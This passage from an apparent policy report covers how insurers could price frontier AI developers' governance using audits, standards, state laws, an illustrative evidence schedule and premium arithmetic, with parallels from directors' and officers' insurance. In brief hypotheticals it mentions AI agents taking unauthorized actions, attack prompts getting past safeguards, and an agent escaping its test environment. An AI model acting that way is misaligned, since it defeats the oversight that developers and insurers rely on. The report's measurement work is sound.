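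If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the developer happy. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They think someone other than the developer should pay for level 3 audits. The insurers in the tower could hire the auditor jointly and add the cost to the premium. They would lose money if the auditor missed something serious, so they would have little reason to reward a lenient auditor.

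Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for months or years, and their role is closest to a level 3 audit. They have far better access and fresher information than an annual auditor because they can watch decisions as they happen instead of reading the minutes later. For example, an embedded evaluator may be in the room when an executive refuses the security team's request for two more weeks of tests.

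Evidence from evaluators who work inside a developer is hard to compare across companies, because each evaluator sees only one of them. After a year, the evaluator may also have friends there and be reluctant to embarrass them. One organization could reduce both problems by placing teams in several developers, moving people between them, and giving every team the same list of things to record. Developers would have to trust that organization not to pass their secrets to competitors.

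### Standards and certificates

A certificate confirms that a company has met a published standard. Dawson and Wahl (2026) say in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* that Armilla, where they work, already considers certificates and other outside assessments when it underwrites AI policies. They mention ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

Standards differ greatly in how much they require. Trout and colleagues compare how four of them deal with invented answers, a common cause of complaints about AI. ISO 42001 doesn't mention the problem and requires only that organizations define and document how they check their systems. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework recommends, but doesn't require, ways to measure and reduce invented answers. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, has a general control for invalid output. AIUC-1 requires companies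 to have specific safeguards and pass third-party tests.

Two companies could hold the same ISO certificate even if one's chatbot invents answers ten times as often as the other's. An insurer would be more likely to notice the difference by comparing their AIUC-1 results. AIUC-1 also stays up to date because its publisher revises it and requires tests every quarter. ISO will probably revise its standard about every five years.

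Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, publishes AIUC-1. Trout and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest and say that coauthors from outside the company checked the comparison but take no position on the standard's merits. The company has a financial reason to make the standard accurate if it shares in the losses on the policies it helps to sell. It also has a reason to make the standard easy enough for many paying customers to pass.

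Even if AIUC-1 works well, it does not address most of a frontier developer's risk. It covers businesses that deploy AI agents and has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. If a developer certified a customer-service agent under AIUC-1, its insurer would still know little about how the developer trains new models or protects them from theft.

Certificates also divide companies into only two groups. If all twelve frontier developers pass, an insurer can't use the certificates to charge them different prices. It would need the underlying test scores.

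### Public scorecards

A few organizations already grade frontier developers side by side. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Five other companies received grades in the D range. Outside experts assigned the grades, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey.

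The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores how much companies disclose. The average score in its December 2025 edition was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14.

An underwriter can read these scorecards for free, and each applies one scale to every company. But the organizations that publish them can't inspect a developer's records, so they can't verify most of what it says. The transparency index also rewards disclosure rather than good practice, so a developer that clearly describes a weak safeguard can score higher than one that doesn't disclose a strong one. An underwriter could use a low score to decide what to ask about, but giving IBM a discount for its score of 95 would be risky.

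### What the law will produce

Illinois will produce the first compulsory audits in the United States. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any deviations, and recommend improvements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the auditor's pay can't depend on the results.

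The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed it, gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry them out, which an insurer would want to know.

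However, the auditor mostly checks whether a developer has kept its own promises. The bill requires every large developer to publish a safety framework covering the same subjects, but lets each choose its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon, while another promises to act only if the model could guide the whole project. If both keep their promises, both pass the audit, although the first is more cautious.

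The bill also addresses only catastrophic risks, defined as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage in one incident. Most claims developers now face are much smaller. A wrongful-death suit over one user's suicide would fall outside the definition, and so would a $50 million claim over bad medical advice, even though the medical claim could exhaust the largest AI policy Munich Re offers.

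Other laws have a similar gap. Brundage and colleagues found that California's and New York's frontier laws don't cover harms such as emotional dependence on AI and encouragement of self-harm, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly covers them.

Insurers will be able to read part of each Illinois audit, because the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the audit report. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would weaken its security if published, which could include the weaknesses an underwriter most wants to know about. The bill exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests. But the developer must keep a complete copy, so an insurer could ask to see it before offering cover.

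The bill also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The public can't request those reports either. From 2029 the state will publish anonymous totals. These could help insurers estimate how often such incidents happen across the industry, but not identify which developer has the most.

Neither California's existing frontier AI law nor New York's RAISE Act requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). CIO Dive reports that California has since passed SB 813, which sets out how outside organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

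SB 813 might eventually help insurers more than the Illinois audits. An earlier version directed a new state commission to publish auditing standards, procedures and criteria, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Insurers could compare the results if auditors applied the same criteria to every developer. But if only the two or three most confident developers asked for an assessment, insurers would have no results for the developers that worried them most.

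Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must report on the risks of their most capable models to the European Commission's AI Office. Insurers do not receive the full reports, so an underwriter would again have to ask the developer for a copy.

In September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check them, use an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the process. The document is one page long, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

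Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. Six companies could hire six auditors who use six different methods. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could settle on a common method at those meetings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also sees a large loophole in the accord's provisions for auditors. She runs a company that sells AI assessments, so stricter rules could bring it more business.

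The federal government also tests some models. Under an executive order from June 2026, it can examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release if the developers agree, according to Newsday. The results would be valuable to insurers if the government used the same tests for every developer, but the process is confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish the framework for these reviews. Without the framework, an insurer that learned a model had passed wouldn't know what the government had tested.

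### A sample schedule

Insurers could agree on a one-page schedule of results and ask every developer for it, without waiting for a law to require one. The following version is illustrative. No insurer is known to use it, and nobody has shown that its measures predict losses.

| Item | Measure | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a release | Releases in the past year that the safety team opposed, and how many went ahead | Auditor, from records and private interviews |
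| Tests before release | Share of required tests that staff finished before launch | Auditor, who repeats a sample |
| Dangerous abilities | Scores on the same hacking and biology tests, with safeguards on and off | Government institute |
| Resistance to misuse | Share of 1,000 secret attack prompts that get past the safeguards | Independent testers |
| Invented answers | Error rate on the same medical, legal and financial tasks | Independent testers |
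| Control of agents | Unauthorized actions for every million agent tasks, including internal tests | Auditor, from a sample of logs |
| Withdrawal of a faulty model | Minutes needed to stop 95% of requests in a surprise drill | Auditor, who watches the drill |
| Protection from theft | Hours before staff notice a simulated theft of a model | Security testers |
| Internal models | Share of models in internal use that have a current risk assessment | Auditor, from computing records |
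| Incident records | Share of incidents the auditor finds that the developer had already recorded | Auditor |

The schedule mixes evidence about models with evidence about the company. The tests of dangerous abilities, misuse and invented answers concern particular models, so the testers would have to repeat them after every major release. The auditor could check the other items once or twice a year, and again after a serious incident.

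Developers might accept such a schedule more readily than a request for a full audit report, because the results reveal few secrets. A competitor who learned that a developer can withdraw a model in 20 minutes wouldn't learn how the model works. But an insurer could use that figure to estimate the worst loss it has to plan for. If another developer took nine hours, its faulty model would answer 27 times as many requests before the developer withdrew it, assuming both models were equally busy.

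Some of the numbers would still need interpretation. If a safety team opposed no releases last year, the models may all have been ready, or the team's members may have been afraid to object. The auditor could find out which by interviewing them without their managers present. A developer with good logs would also find more unauthorized actions by its agents than one with poor logs, and so could look worse. The last item in the schedule helps here. If an auditor finds ten incidents in a developer's files and the developer had recorded only four, an insurer shouldn't trust that developer's low count of unauthorized actions.

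## How would governance evidence change the price, and what would refusing an audit cost?

An underwriter who had a developer's results on such a schedule would still have to turn them into dollars. The pricing formula for the dosing company needs one more term here, the ambiguity load:

$$\text{premium} = \frac{\text{expected loss} + \text{expenses} + \text{capital load} + \text{ambiguity load}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

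Suppose an insurer is pricing a $100 million layer of a developer's insurance tower. It puts the chance of losing the whole layer at 2% a year, so the expected loss is $2 million. It sets aside $40 million of capital, on which its owners want an 8% return, and expects $500,000 of expenses. It doesn't much trust the 2% estimate, so it adds $1 million, half the expected loss. With a 5% profit margin, the premium is about $7.1 million. Different kinds of governance evidence would lower different parts of that price.

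| What the insurer learns | Expected loss | Capital load | Ambiguity load | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | $2 million | $3.2 million | $1 million | $7.1 million |
| Better safeguards have halved the chance of a loss | $1 million | $3.2 million | $0.5 million | $5.5 million |
| The developer can withdraw a faulty model quickly, so the insurer sets aside only $20 million | $2 million | $1.6 million | $1 million | $5.4 million |
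| An audit confirms the 2% estimate | $2 million | $3.2 million | None | $6 million |

In the last row, the developer saves about $1 million a year only because the insurer now trusts its own estimate.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to base prices on test scores and on the safeguards a customer has installed. They add that an audit report can speed up underwriting, which would reduce the expenses in the formula. For frontier developers, though, nobody knows yet how much a good test result should change the 2%.

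Ambiguity can also work through the capital load. Walker and Dietz (2012), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, describe a cautious insurer that doesn't average the experts' estimates. It holds enough capital to survive whichever expert turns out to be right:

$$Z = \min\{x : \max_{\pi} P_{\pi}(\text{loss} > x) \le \theta\}$$

Here *Z* is the capital, each *π* is one expert's model of the risk, and *θ* is the highest chance of ruin that managers or regulators will accept. For example, a reinsurer might lose $1 billion if a widely used model fails. One expert puts the chance at 0.1% a year and another at 0.8%. The average is 0.45%, just inside a 0.5% limit, so a reinsurer that averaged the two would need no capital for this event. The cautious reinsurer has to plan for 0.8%, which exceeds the limit, so it needs the full $1 billion. At an 8% cost of capital, that costs $80 million a year, while the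 expected annual loss at the average estimate is $4.5 million. If an audit persuaded the pessimistic expert that the chance was 0.4%, the reinsurer would no longer have to pay the $80 million.

In practice, Walker and Dietz, whose research program received funding from Munich Re, think many insurers set ambiguity loads by rules of thumb and rough calculations.

### What do underwriters charge for not knowing?

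The most detailed measurements of the ambiguity load are more than 30 years old and don't concern AI. In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992), 463 professional actuaries priced a one-year warranty on a computer part that cost $100 to repair. Some read that experts agreed on the chance of a breakdown. Others read the same number as a "best estimate," with a warning that the experts disagreed and that the actuaries shouldn't be confident in it. The expected loss was the same for both groups, so any difference in price had to come from the ambiguity. The survey also varied whether the parts would fail independently or all together.

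| Price implied by the average answer, for each $1 of expected loss | Experts agree | Experts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Parts fail independently | $1.18 | $1.79 |
| All parts fail together | $1.67 | $2.78 |

A flaw in a frontier model resembles the most expensive case, since experts disagree about the risk and many customers could be harmed at once. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports the median prices actuaries gave for an extreme version, with 100,000 computers and a 1% chance that all of them fail. Ambiguity raised the price per computer from about $1.22 to $11.11, although no more than 22 actuaries answered any one version. Six other actuaries refused to insure at all, five of them when the risk was both ambiguous and shared.

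One actuary, who wrote the calculations on the form, priced a 35% chance of losing $100,000 at $35,000 when the probability was known, and multiplied that by 1.25 to charge $43,750 when it was ambiguous. But of the 70 actuaries who left notes about their reasoning, 30 calculated the expected loss and then wrote down a higher price without explaining the increase. A developer can't look up how much an audit would save it if the underwriter sets the increase by intuition.

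In the study that produced the earthquake ratios of 1.43 to 1.77, Kunreuther and his coauthors also asked underwriters to price cover for a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, which is an expected loss of $10,000. In some versions the experts disagreed about the probability, and in some the loss could be anything from zero to $2 million. The prices exclude expenses and profit.

| What the underwriter knew | Unnamed risk | Earthquake at a factory | Leaking underground tank |
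|---|---|---|---|
| Probability and loss | $15,900 | $19,600 | $17,500 |
| Loss only | $24,400 | $23,300 | $27,000 |
| Probability only | $17,900 | $23,800 | $24,400 |
| Neither with confidence | $27,000 | $29,400 | $32,300 |

Disagreement about the probability alone raised the price by 19% to 54%, and uncertainty about both raised it by 50% to 84%. Only about a fifth of the underwriters replied, and each column is based on 23 to 32 answers.

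Reinsurers gave similar answers when Kunreuther and colleagues asked them about a defective product, which is probably closer to a faulty AI model than an earthquake. They wanted about 69% more when experts disagreed about the probability, and twice as much when the size of the loss was uncertain too. But only 9% of reinsurers replied, and their average price for an unnamed, well-understood risk was below the expected loss. An insurer that charged such a price would lose money, so the answers are a poor guide to actual quotes.

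A later experiment found a smaller effect. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked American insurers to price flood, hurricane and fire cover using advice from two risk-modeling firms. When the advice was ambiguous, the insurers wanted 25% to 30% more than when both firms put the chance of damage at 1%. But in the ambiguous versions the firms' figures ran from 0.5% to 2%, and an insurer that averaged the two ends would use 1.25% and charge 25% more. Much of the increase could therefore come from averaging rather than from aversion to ambiguity.

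The same experiment suggests that a developer might pay more for insurance if its auditors confidently contradict each other than if they admit to the same uncertainty. For hurricanes, the insurers wanted 13.9% more when one firm said 0.5% and the other 2% than when both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. The difference was 8.5% for floods, but for house fires the insurers wanted less when the firms disagreed. Cabantous and colleagues had expected insurers to take disagreement as a sign that somebody was incompetent.

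Competition might also shrink the ambiguity load. Camerer and Kunreuther (1989), in *Experimental markets for insurance*, had people trade insurance in a laboratory, and ambiguity did not affect prices. People who trade repeatedly can learn from their mistakes. But an insurer with perhaps a dozen possible customers and almost no claims will learn much more slowly, so an ambiguity load could last for years in this market.

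Insurers also have a sound reason to charge more when a risk is uncertain, which Hogarth and Kunreuther take from the decision researcher Jeryl Mumpower. Suppose a developer has a 3% chance each year of a loss that uses up a $100 million layer of cover, but three insurers estimate the chance at 2%, 3% and 4% and offer to cover the layer for $2 million, $3 million and $4 million. The developer takes the cheapest offer, and that insurer loses an average of $1 million a year. Economists call this the winner's curse, and insurers who expect it add something to every uncertain quote. If all three had read the same reliable audit, their estimates would have been closer together and they could have added less.

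An insurer can also add the load twice. If an actuary adds 25% for ambiguity and an underwriter who doesn't know this adds another 25%, the developer pays 56% more. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries tell underwriters what they have already added.

### Why silence becomes expensive

A developer that refuses an audit may pay a higher premium, both because insurers know less about it and because they will wonder why it refused. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, showed how this suspicion can push sellers to reveal what they know. If a seller could easily prove that its product is good but doesn't, buyers conclude that the product is probably not good.

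Suppose five developers each want cover for a $100 million layer. Their chances of losing the whole layer in a year are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Each developer knows its own chance, but insurers know only that the five range from 1% to 5%. To keep the arithmetic simple, insurers charge exactly the expected loss. Without audits, each developer pays the average expected loss of $3 million.

An auditor then offers free and perfectly accurate audits. The 1% developer accepts because its premium will fall to $1 million. The remaining four have an average risk of 3.5%, so insurers raise their price to $3.5 million, which gives the 2% developer even more reason to accept.

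| Developers still silent | Price of silence | What the safest of them would pay after an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% | $3 million | $1 million |
| 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% | $3.5 million | $2 million |
| 3%, 4%, 5% | $4 million | $3 million |
| 4%, 5% | $4.5 million | $4 million |
| 5% | $5 million | $5 million |

The riskiest developer never has an audit but still pays the full price for its risk, even though no law requires disclosure.

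The process stops earlier if audits cost money. If each audit costs $600,000, the 1%, 2% and 3% developers still pay less by being audited. But the 4% developer would pay $4.6 million for insurance and the audit, compared with $4.5 million if it stays silent. So the two riskiest developers stay silent, and each pays $4.5 million.

The outcome also depends on what insurers expect. If they assumed from the start that only the worst developer would stay silent, they would charge any silent developer $5 million, and the 4% developer would pay for the audit after all.

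### The cost of being unauditable

Now add a sixth developer, which is as safe as the best of the other five but is unauditable. Perhaps its records are too poor, or a government customer forbids outsiders to see its work, or its executives simply won't allow it. Insurers can't distinguish this developer from the two risky ones that are silent by choice, so they charge it $4.5 million. With an audit it would have paid $1.6 million, including the auditor's fee. The difference of $2.9 million a year is its cost of being unauditable:

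$$\text{cost of being unauditable} = \text{price of silence} - (\text{premium after an audit} + \text{cost of the audit})$$

That figure comes from invented probabilities, so it is not an estimate of what any real developer would pay. But the way the cost varies with risk should hold more generally. An unauditable developer with a 3% risk would lose $900,000 a year, while one with a 5% risk would gain $1.1 million because insurers would think it slightly safer than it is. Careful companies that can't prove they are careful lose the most. This gives them a strong reason to keep better records and let auditors in, but it gives the most careless company no reason to do either.

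The ambiguity load is a separate charge. The example so far has no such load because insurers know the average risk of the silent group exactly. Suppose they add 20% to the price of silence, close to the smallest increase in the underwriter survey, and that an audit removes this load completely. Silence then costs $5.4 million, so the 4% developer prefers to pay $4.6 million with an audit. That leaves the 5% developer alone in the silent group at $6 million, so it also prefers an audit, for a total of $5.6 million. A modest ambiguity load is therefore enough to make every developer that can give auditors access choose an audit.

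The unauditable developer with a 1% risk then pays $6 million, which is $4.4 million more than with an audit. About $3.4 million of the difference arises because insurers now assume it has a 5% risk, and the other $1 million is the ambiguity load. Real audits won't remove all the ambiguity, and a quick review of one model might remove very little.

Insurers may also refuse to quote any price. Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed reinsurers and found, in preliminary results, that they would usually cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, at a higher price. Reinsurers tended to decline at any price if they suspected they were missing something important or couldn't tell how good their information was. A developer that keeps auditors out may therefore get no policy, even though one with a strange new model may get an expensive policy after a thorough audit.

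An insurer's refusal to offer cover won't show up in anyone's premium. If a developer wants three layers of $100 million and one insurer declines, the two policies it does buy may be priced normally, but it has $100 million less cover than it wanted. A quote can also be high enough to amount to a refusal. An actuary whom Hogarth and Kunreuther consulted about an ambiguous, shared risk said he would either decline it or want a premium "near 100 cents to the dollar," which would give the customer little reason to buy.

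### When silence stays cheap

Silent developers benefit when audits are expensive. In the five-developer example, each increase in the auditor's fee lets another developer stay silent and lowers the premium that silent developers pay.

| Cost of an audit | Developers that choose one | Price of silence | Cost of being unauditable for a developer with a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6 million | 1%, 2%, 3% | $4.5 million | $2.9 million |
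| $1.1 million | 1%, 2% | $4 million | $1.9 million |
| $1.6 million | 1% | $3.5 million | $0.9 million |
| $2.1 million | None | $3 million | None |

A level 2 audit costs about $1 million or more, which would be near the middle of this table for a developer that bought only one such layer. If the developer bought three and all the insurers accepted the same report, the audit cost per layer would fall by two-thirds. Besides the auditor's fee, an audit takes weeks of engineers' time to answer questions, and a developer may worry more about a leaked secret than about a few million dollars of premium.

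Refusing an audit also costs less when there could be an innocent reason for it. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that people can hide bad news if their audience isn't sure they have any news to share. Suppose insurers know that one of the six developers is unauditable and has a 1% risk, but not which one it is. Audits still cost $600,000. Only the auditable developers with 1% and 2% risks choose them. The other three stay silent alongside the unauditable one, and the average risk of these four is 3.25%. Insurers therefore charge a silent developer $3.25 million instead of $4.5 million. The unauditable developer benefits, but so do the three riskiest, which now have a reason to claim that they too are unauditable. That excuse will be harder to make after Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028.

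An audit also has to distinguish between developers. Suppose it gives only a pass or a fail, and the 1%, 2% and 3% developers pass. Insurers can't tell those three apart, so they charge each $2 million. The safest developer still saves money by being audited, but its premium is twice its expected loss. If all five could pass, insurers would keep charging $3 million, and nobody would spend $600,000 on the audit.

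Lawsuits could deter developers from being audited more than the auditor's fee does. Suppose a developer's only cover is the $100 million layer, and it has a 5% chance each year of facing a $2 billion lawsuit, which it would lose one time in five. That gives it the same 1% risk as the safest developer in the example. If an auditor found a memo in which an executive overruled the safety team, the plaintiffs' lawyers could get hold of the report and use the memo at trial, raising their chance of winning from 20% to 25%. The developer's expected losses, insured and uninsured, would then rise by $5 million a year. The audit would save it only $2.9 million, so it would be better off refusing.

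The memo already existed, so plaintiffs might have found it without the audit. An audit that shows a company took reasonable care could also help its defense. But executives have to decide whether to invite the auditor before they know what the auditor will find. If fear of lawsuits leads good developers to refuse audits as well as bad ones, the group that refuses becomes safer on average, and insurers have less reason to charge it more.

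Executives may also worry about their own cover. In October 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, wrote about the voluntary accord that six technology companies had signed in September. According to Hindustan Times, he said an insurer could in some circumstances use a safety problem reported internally under the accord to deny directors' and officers' cover. Sacks was suggesting that insurance could give the accord some force, since executives who ignored a warning would be taking a personal risk.

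Directors' and officers' insurance could discourage people from writing warnings down. Suppose a safety team tells the board in March that an agent might escape from its test environment. In May the company applies for this insurance and states that it knows of nothing likely to lead to a claim. If the agent escapes in July and shareholders sue, the insurer could point to the March report and refuse to pay. An executive who foresees this might tell the safety team in February to report problems only by phone. The people this insurance protects often decide whether to let an auditor in, so concern about their personal liability could lead them to refuse an audit even if it would save the company money.

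Insurers could reduce this fear by agreeing in writing not to deny cover over any problem that the developer reported and fixed within, for example, 30 days. Also, if the developer shows them the warning before the policy begins, they can't later accuse it of hiding the problem, although they might exclude the problem from cover or charge more.

A developer can also avoid a higher premium for withholding governance evidence by not buying the policy. American states set up funds that covered owners of underground storage tanks for about a tenth of what commercial insurers would have charged, according to an estimate that Kunreuther and colleagues cite. Owners who could use these funds had little reason to satisfy a private insurer. A frontier developer with a captive insurer, or with enough cash to pay its own claims, is in a similar position.

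### Who would see the price?

Insurers and their customers usually keep premiums confidential. A developer's finance director might know that refusing an audit added $3 million to its premium, but investors, regulators and competitors would not.

A company could disclose the figure in its prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its directors' and officers' insurance is becoming more expensive, but a company with excellent governance could face the same increase if it grew quickly or if every insurer raised its prices. Investors would learn much more from the premium, the limit and the reason the insurer gave for the increase.

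Coverage limits sometimes become public when premiums don't, as with OpenAI's reported $300 million. If developers that accepted audits regularly announced limits of $500 million and the others announced $50 million, people would notice. They still couldn't be sure whether insurers had refused to sell the others more or those developers had chosen to buy less.

Loan agreements could set the cost more precisely. Suppose a bank lends a developer $10 billion and adds 0.05 percentage points to the interest rate unless the developer has $300 million of AI liability cover from an insurer that has read its audit. Without that cover, the developer pays an extra $5 million a year in interest. If it has to publish the agreement, anyone can see that cost.

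In 2006, the law professor Sean Griffith made the broader proposal that the US Securities and Exchange Commission should require public companies to disclose the details of their directors' and officers' insurance, including the premium. Insurers ask about governance and lose money if they misjudge it, so their prices could help investors recognize badly governed companies. The same rule could apply to AI liability cover, at least for publicly traded developers.

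A premium disclosed without the policy's other terms could mislead people. A developer that pays $4 million for a $100 million layer may be riskier than one that pays $6 million, if the cheaper policy pays only after the first $500 million of losses and excludes copyright claims. A useful rule would require disclosure of the premium, limit, retention and main exclusions together.

Companies might object that plaintiffs would use a published limit to decide how much to ask for. Once a lawsuit has begun, American federal courts already require defendants to give plaintiffs a copy of any insurance policy that might cover the judgment. Publishing the limit would let plaintiffs see it earlier, while they are still deciding whether to sue.

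A broker could measure the cost of being unauditable by asking one insurer for two quotes on the same layer, one that depends on an independent audit and one that doesn't. If the insurer quoted $4 million with the audit and $7 million without it, and the audit cost $600,000, refusing would cost the developer $2.4 million a year, including any ambiguity load. This method is more direct than comparing two developers, which wouldn't isolate the cost even with full disclosure, because they also differ in size, products and legal history.

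## Have insurers priced governance in other industries, and did it reduce losses?

Insurers have charged some badly governed companies more for decades, but it is much harder to show that the higher prices prevented losses. Insurance can make a company less careful. Suppose a factory has ten accidents a year without insurance and fourteen with it. If the insurer's inspectors then bring the number down to eleven, they have prevented three accidents, but the factory still has one more than it had without insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the term "net regulatory effect" for cases in which an insurer's efforts outweigh the carelessness its cover creates. This effect is difficult to measure because nobody sees how the same companies would have behaved without insurance.

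Four kinds of insurance offer some evidence: cover for company directors, nuclear plants, computer networks and anesthesiologists.

### Directors' and officers' insurance

Directors' and officers' insurance is the closest parallel to pricing a frontier developer's governance, because its underwriters have to judge how well a company controls its own managers. Premiums are usually secret, but Canada required public companies to disclose theirs. *The Directors' and Officers' Insurance Premium* (Core, 2000) used those disclosures to compare 110 firms with fiscal years ending between June 1993 and May 1994. The study started with 246 firms and excluded 84 that had no such insurance. Most of the others it excluded had cover from a parent company or hadn't disclosed the full premium.

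Core measured nine features of each firm's governance and adjusted for size, profitability, past lawsuits, the chief executive's experience and exposure to American courts. Five of the nine had a statistically significant link to the premium. Firms paid more when insiders controlled more of the votes, when insiders owned less of the company's value, when fewer directors came from outside, when the chief executive had appointed more of those outside directors, and when top managers had employment contracts.

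Votes and ownership have opposite effects because a shareholder can control a firm while bearing little of its losses. About a third of the Canadian firms had more than one class of shares, so a founder might hold 60% of the votes but only 10% of the value. The founder could force through a bad acquisition and bear a tenth of the loss, while the other shareholders would bear the rest and have a reason to sue.

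Core combined the nine features into one score. A firm whose governance was one standard deviation weaker than average, which would put it below roughly five firms in six, paid about 32% more than an otherwise similar firm. Part of this difference arose because weakly governed firms chose limits about 18% higher. For the same limit, they paid about 23% more.

The 32% figure probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Core weighted the nine features by how well they predicted these same premiums, so the score should fit his 110 firms better than it would fit others. In a separate check, he found that firms whose premiums were high for their business risk also tended to overpay their chief executives, which earlier research had linked to poor results later. The insurers therefore seem to have detected a real problem at these companies.

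Core studied prices rather than losses. Gillan and Panasian's *On Lawsuits, Corporate Governance, and Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance* adds some evidence on losses, also from Canada. Firms that paid higher premiums were more likely to be sued, which suggests that insurers could recognize the riskier ones. But firms with more cover were also more likely to be sued. Managers may take less care once they are insured, firms that expect lawsuits may buy more cover, or lawyers may prefer defendants whose insurers can pay. In each case, insurers predicted lawsuits but did not prevent them. Some later research has not found that good governance lowers premiums.

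### How underwriters judged managers

*Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (Baker and Griffith, 2007) describes how underwriters set these prices, based on interviews with 41 professionals in the American market between late 2004 and early 2006. They included 21 underwriters from 14 companies. The underwriters said they started with a price from a formula, which used the insured company's stock-market value and, at most insurers, its industry. Many insurers also used the volatility of its shares and some accounting ratios. The underwriter then added or subtracted percentages for everything else, including governance.

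Some underwriters raised or lowered the price by up to 15% based on a governance grade from an outside ratings firm. One insurer with a fairly strict scoring system charged a company 10% to 20% more if its board scored very poorly. A broker thought underwriters' judgments could move the price by 40% either way. If the formula gave $1 million, two underwriters could quote the same company $600,000 and $1.4 million. Governance would account for only part of that range, which reflects all of an underwriter's judgments about a company.

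The underwriters cared less about formal rules than about what they called culture and character. One asked a finance chief whether his company had ever polluted an aquifer. He replied, "It was a small aquifer," and argued that the contamination was slight. The underwriter concluded that he would explain problems away instead of fixing them. An underwriter might learn something similar by asking an AI executive why the company put a model on sale over its safety team's objections.

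Underwriters' impressions from meetings are hard to compare across companies. Actuaries at the insurers doubted that underwriters applied the same standards from one customer to the next. One said that underwriters often left an assistant to enter the ratings in the insurer's records, so the entries might not match what the underwriter believed. A former underwriter recalled senior colleagues sitting around a table and picking a number from experience. The interviews are good evidence that governance affected prices, but they can't show how accurately insurers priced it.

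Competition also weakened the effect. Insurance markets alternate between hard periods, when capital is scarce and insurers can be choosy, and soft periods, when they compete for customers. Underwriters began to ask detailed questions about governance after scandals such as Enron's collapse in 2001. By the time of the interviews, prices were falling, and one broker said the extra scrutiny had already started to fade. An underwriter complained that anyone who asked a hard question now went to the back of the line.

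Even in a hard market, the price difference can understate the difference in risk. Shareholder lawsuits almost always settle within the insurance limit, partly because lawyers find it easier to collect from an insurer than from an executive. Suppose two companies each have a $100 million limit and a 2% chance a year of a scandal, which would cost shareholders $100 million at the first company and $400 million at the second. If both cases would settle for the limit, the insurer expects to pay $2 million a year on each policy and charges both companies the same, although the expected harm to shareholders is four times as large at the second.

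*Ensuring Corporate Misconduct*, Baker and Griffith's later book, seems more pessimistic. According to *Failed Governance* (2018), an essay about the book, they found that premiums don't vary with risk. The 2007 article says only that insurers try to make them vary, so the two accounts may just differ over how well insurers succeeded. Core's data strongly suggest that governance affected prices in Canada, at least in the early 1990s.

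Baker and Griffith's *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007) reports that after selling a policy, insurers neither monitored the company's governance nor managed the cost of its legal defense. One explanation it gives is that managers buy the insurance with shareholders' money, partly for their own protection, and have little reason to choose an insurer that will supervise them.

At least one insurer did try to help its customers prevent lawsuits. *A Critique of Requiring Mandatory D&O Insurer Rotation* (The D&O Diary, 2020) describes the program from the perspective of someone who worked on it early in his career. The program failed commercially, and he doubts that it would have improved governance even if customers had wanted it. One insider's recollection isn't strong evidence, but it fits what Baker and Griffith heard.

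Directors' and officers' insurers had a financial stake, decades of claims and direct access to executives, but they mostly did not try to change companies' governance after setting a price. Baker and Griffith think the premium might be more useful as a signal to investors, which is the idea behind Griffith's proposal to make companies publish it.

### Nuclear power

American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes how the liability pool sends engineers to inspect plants, gather information for underwriting and rating, and recommend ways to make accidents less likely or less severe. These inspections supplement those by the federal regulator and by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The pool inspects independently but talks to both organizations to avoid duplicating work.

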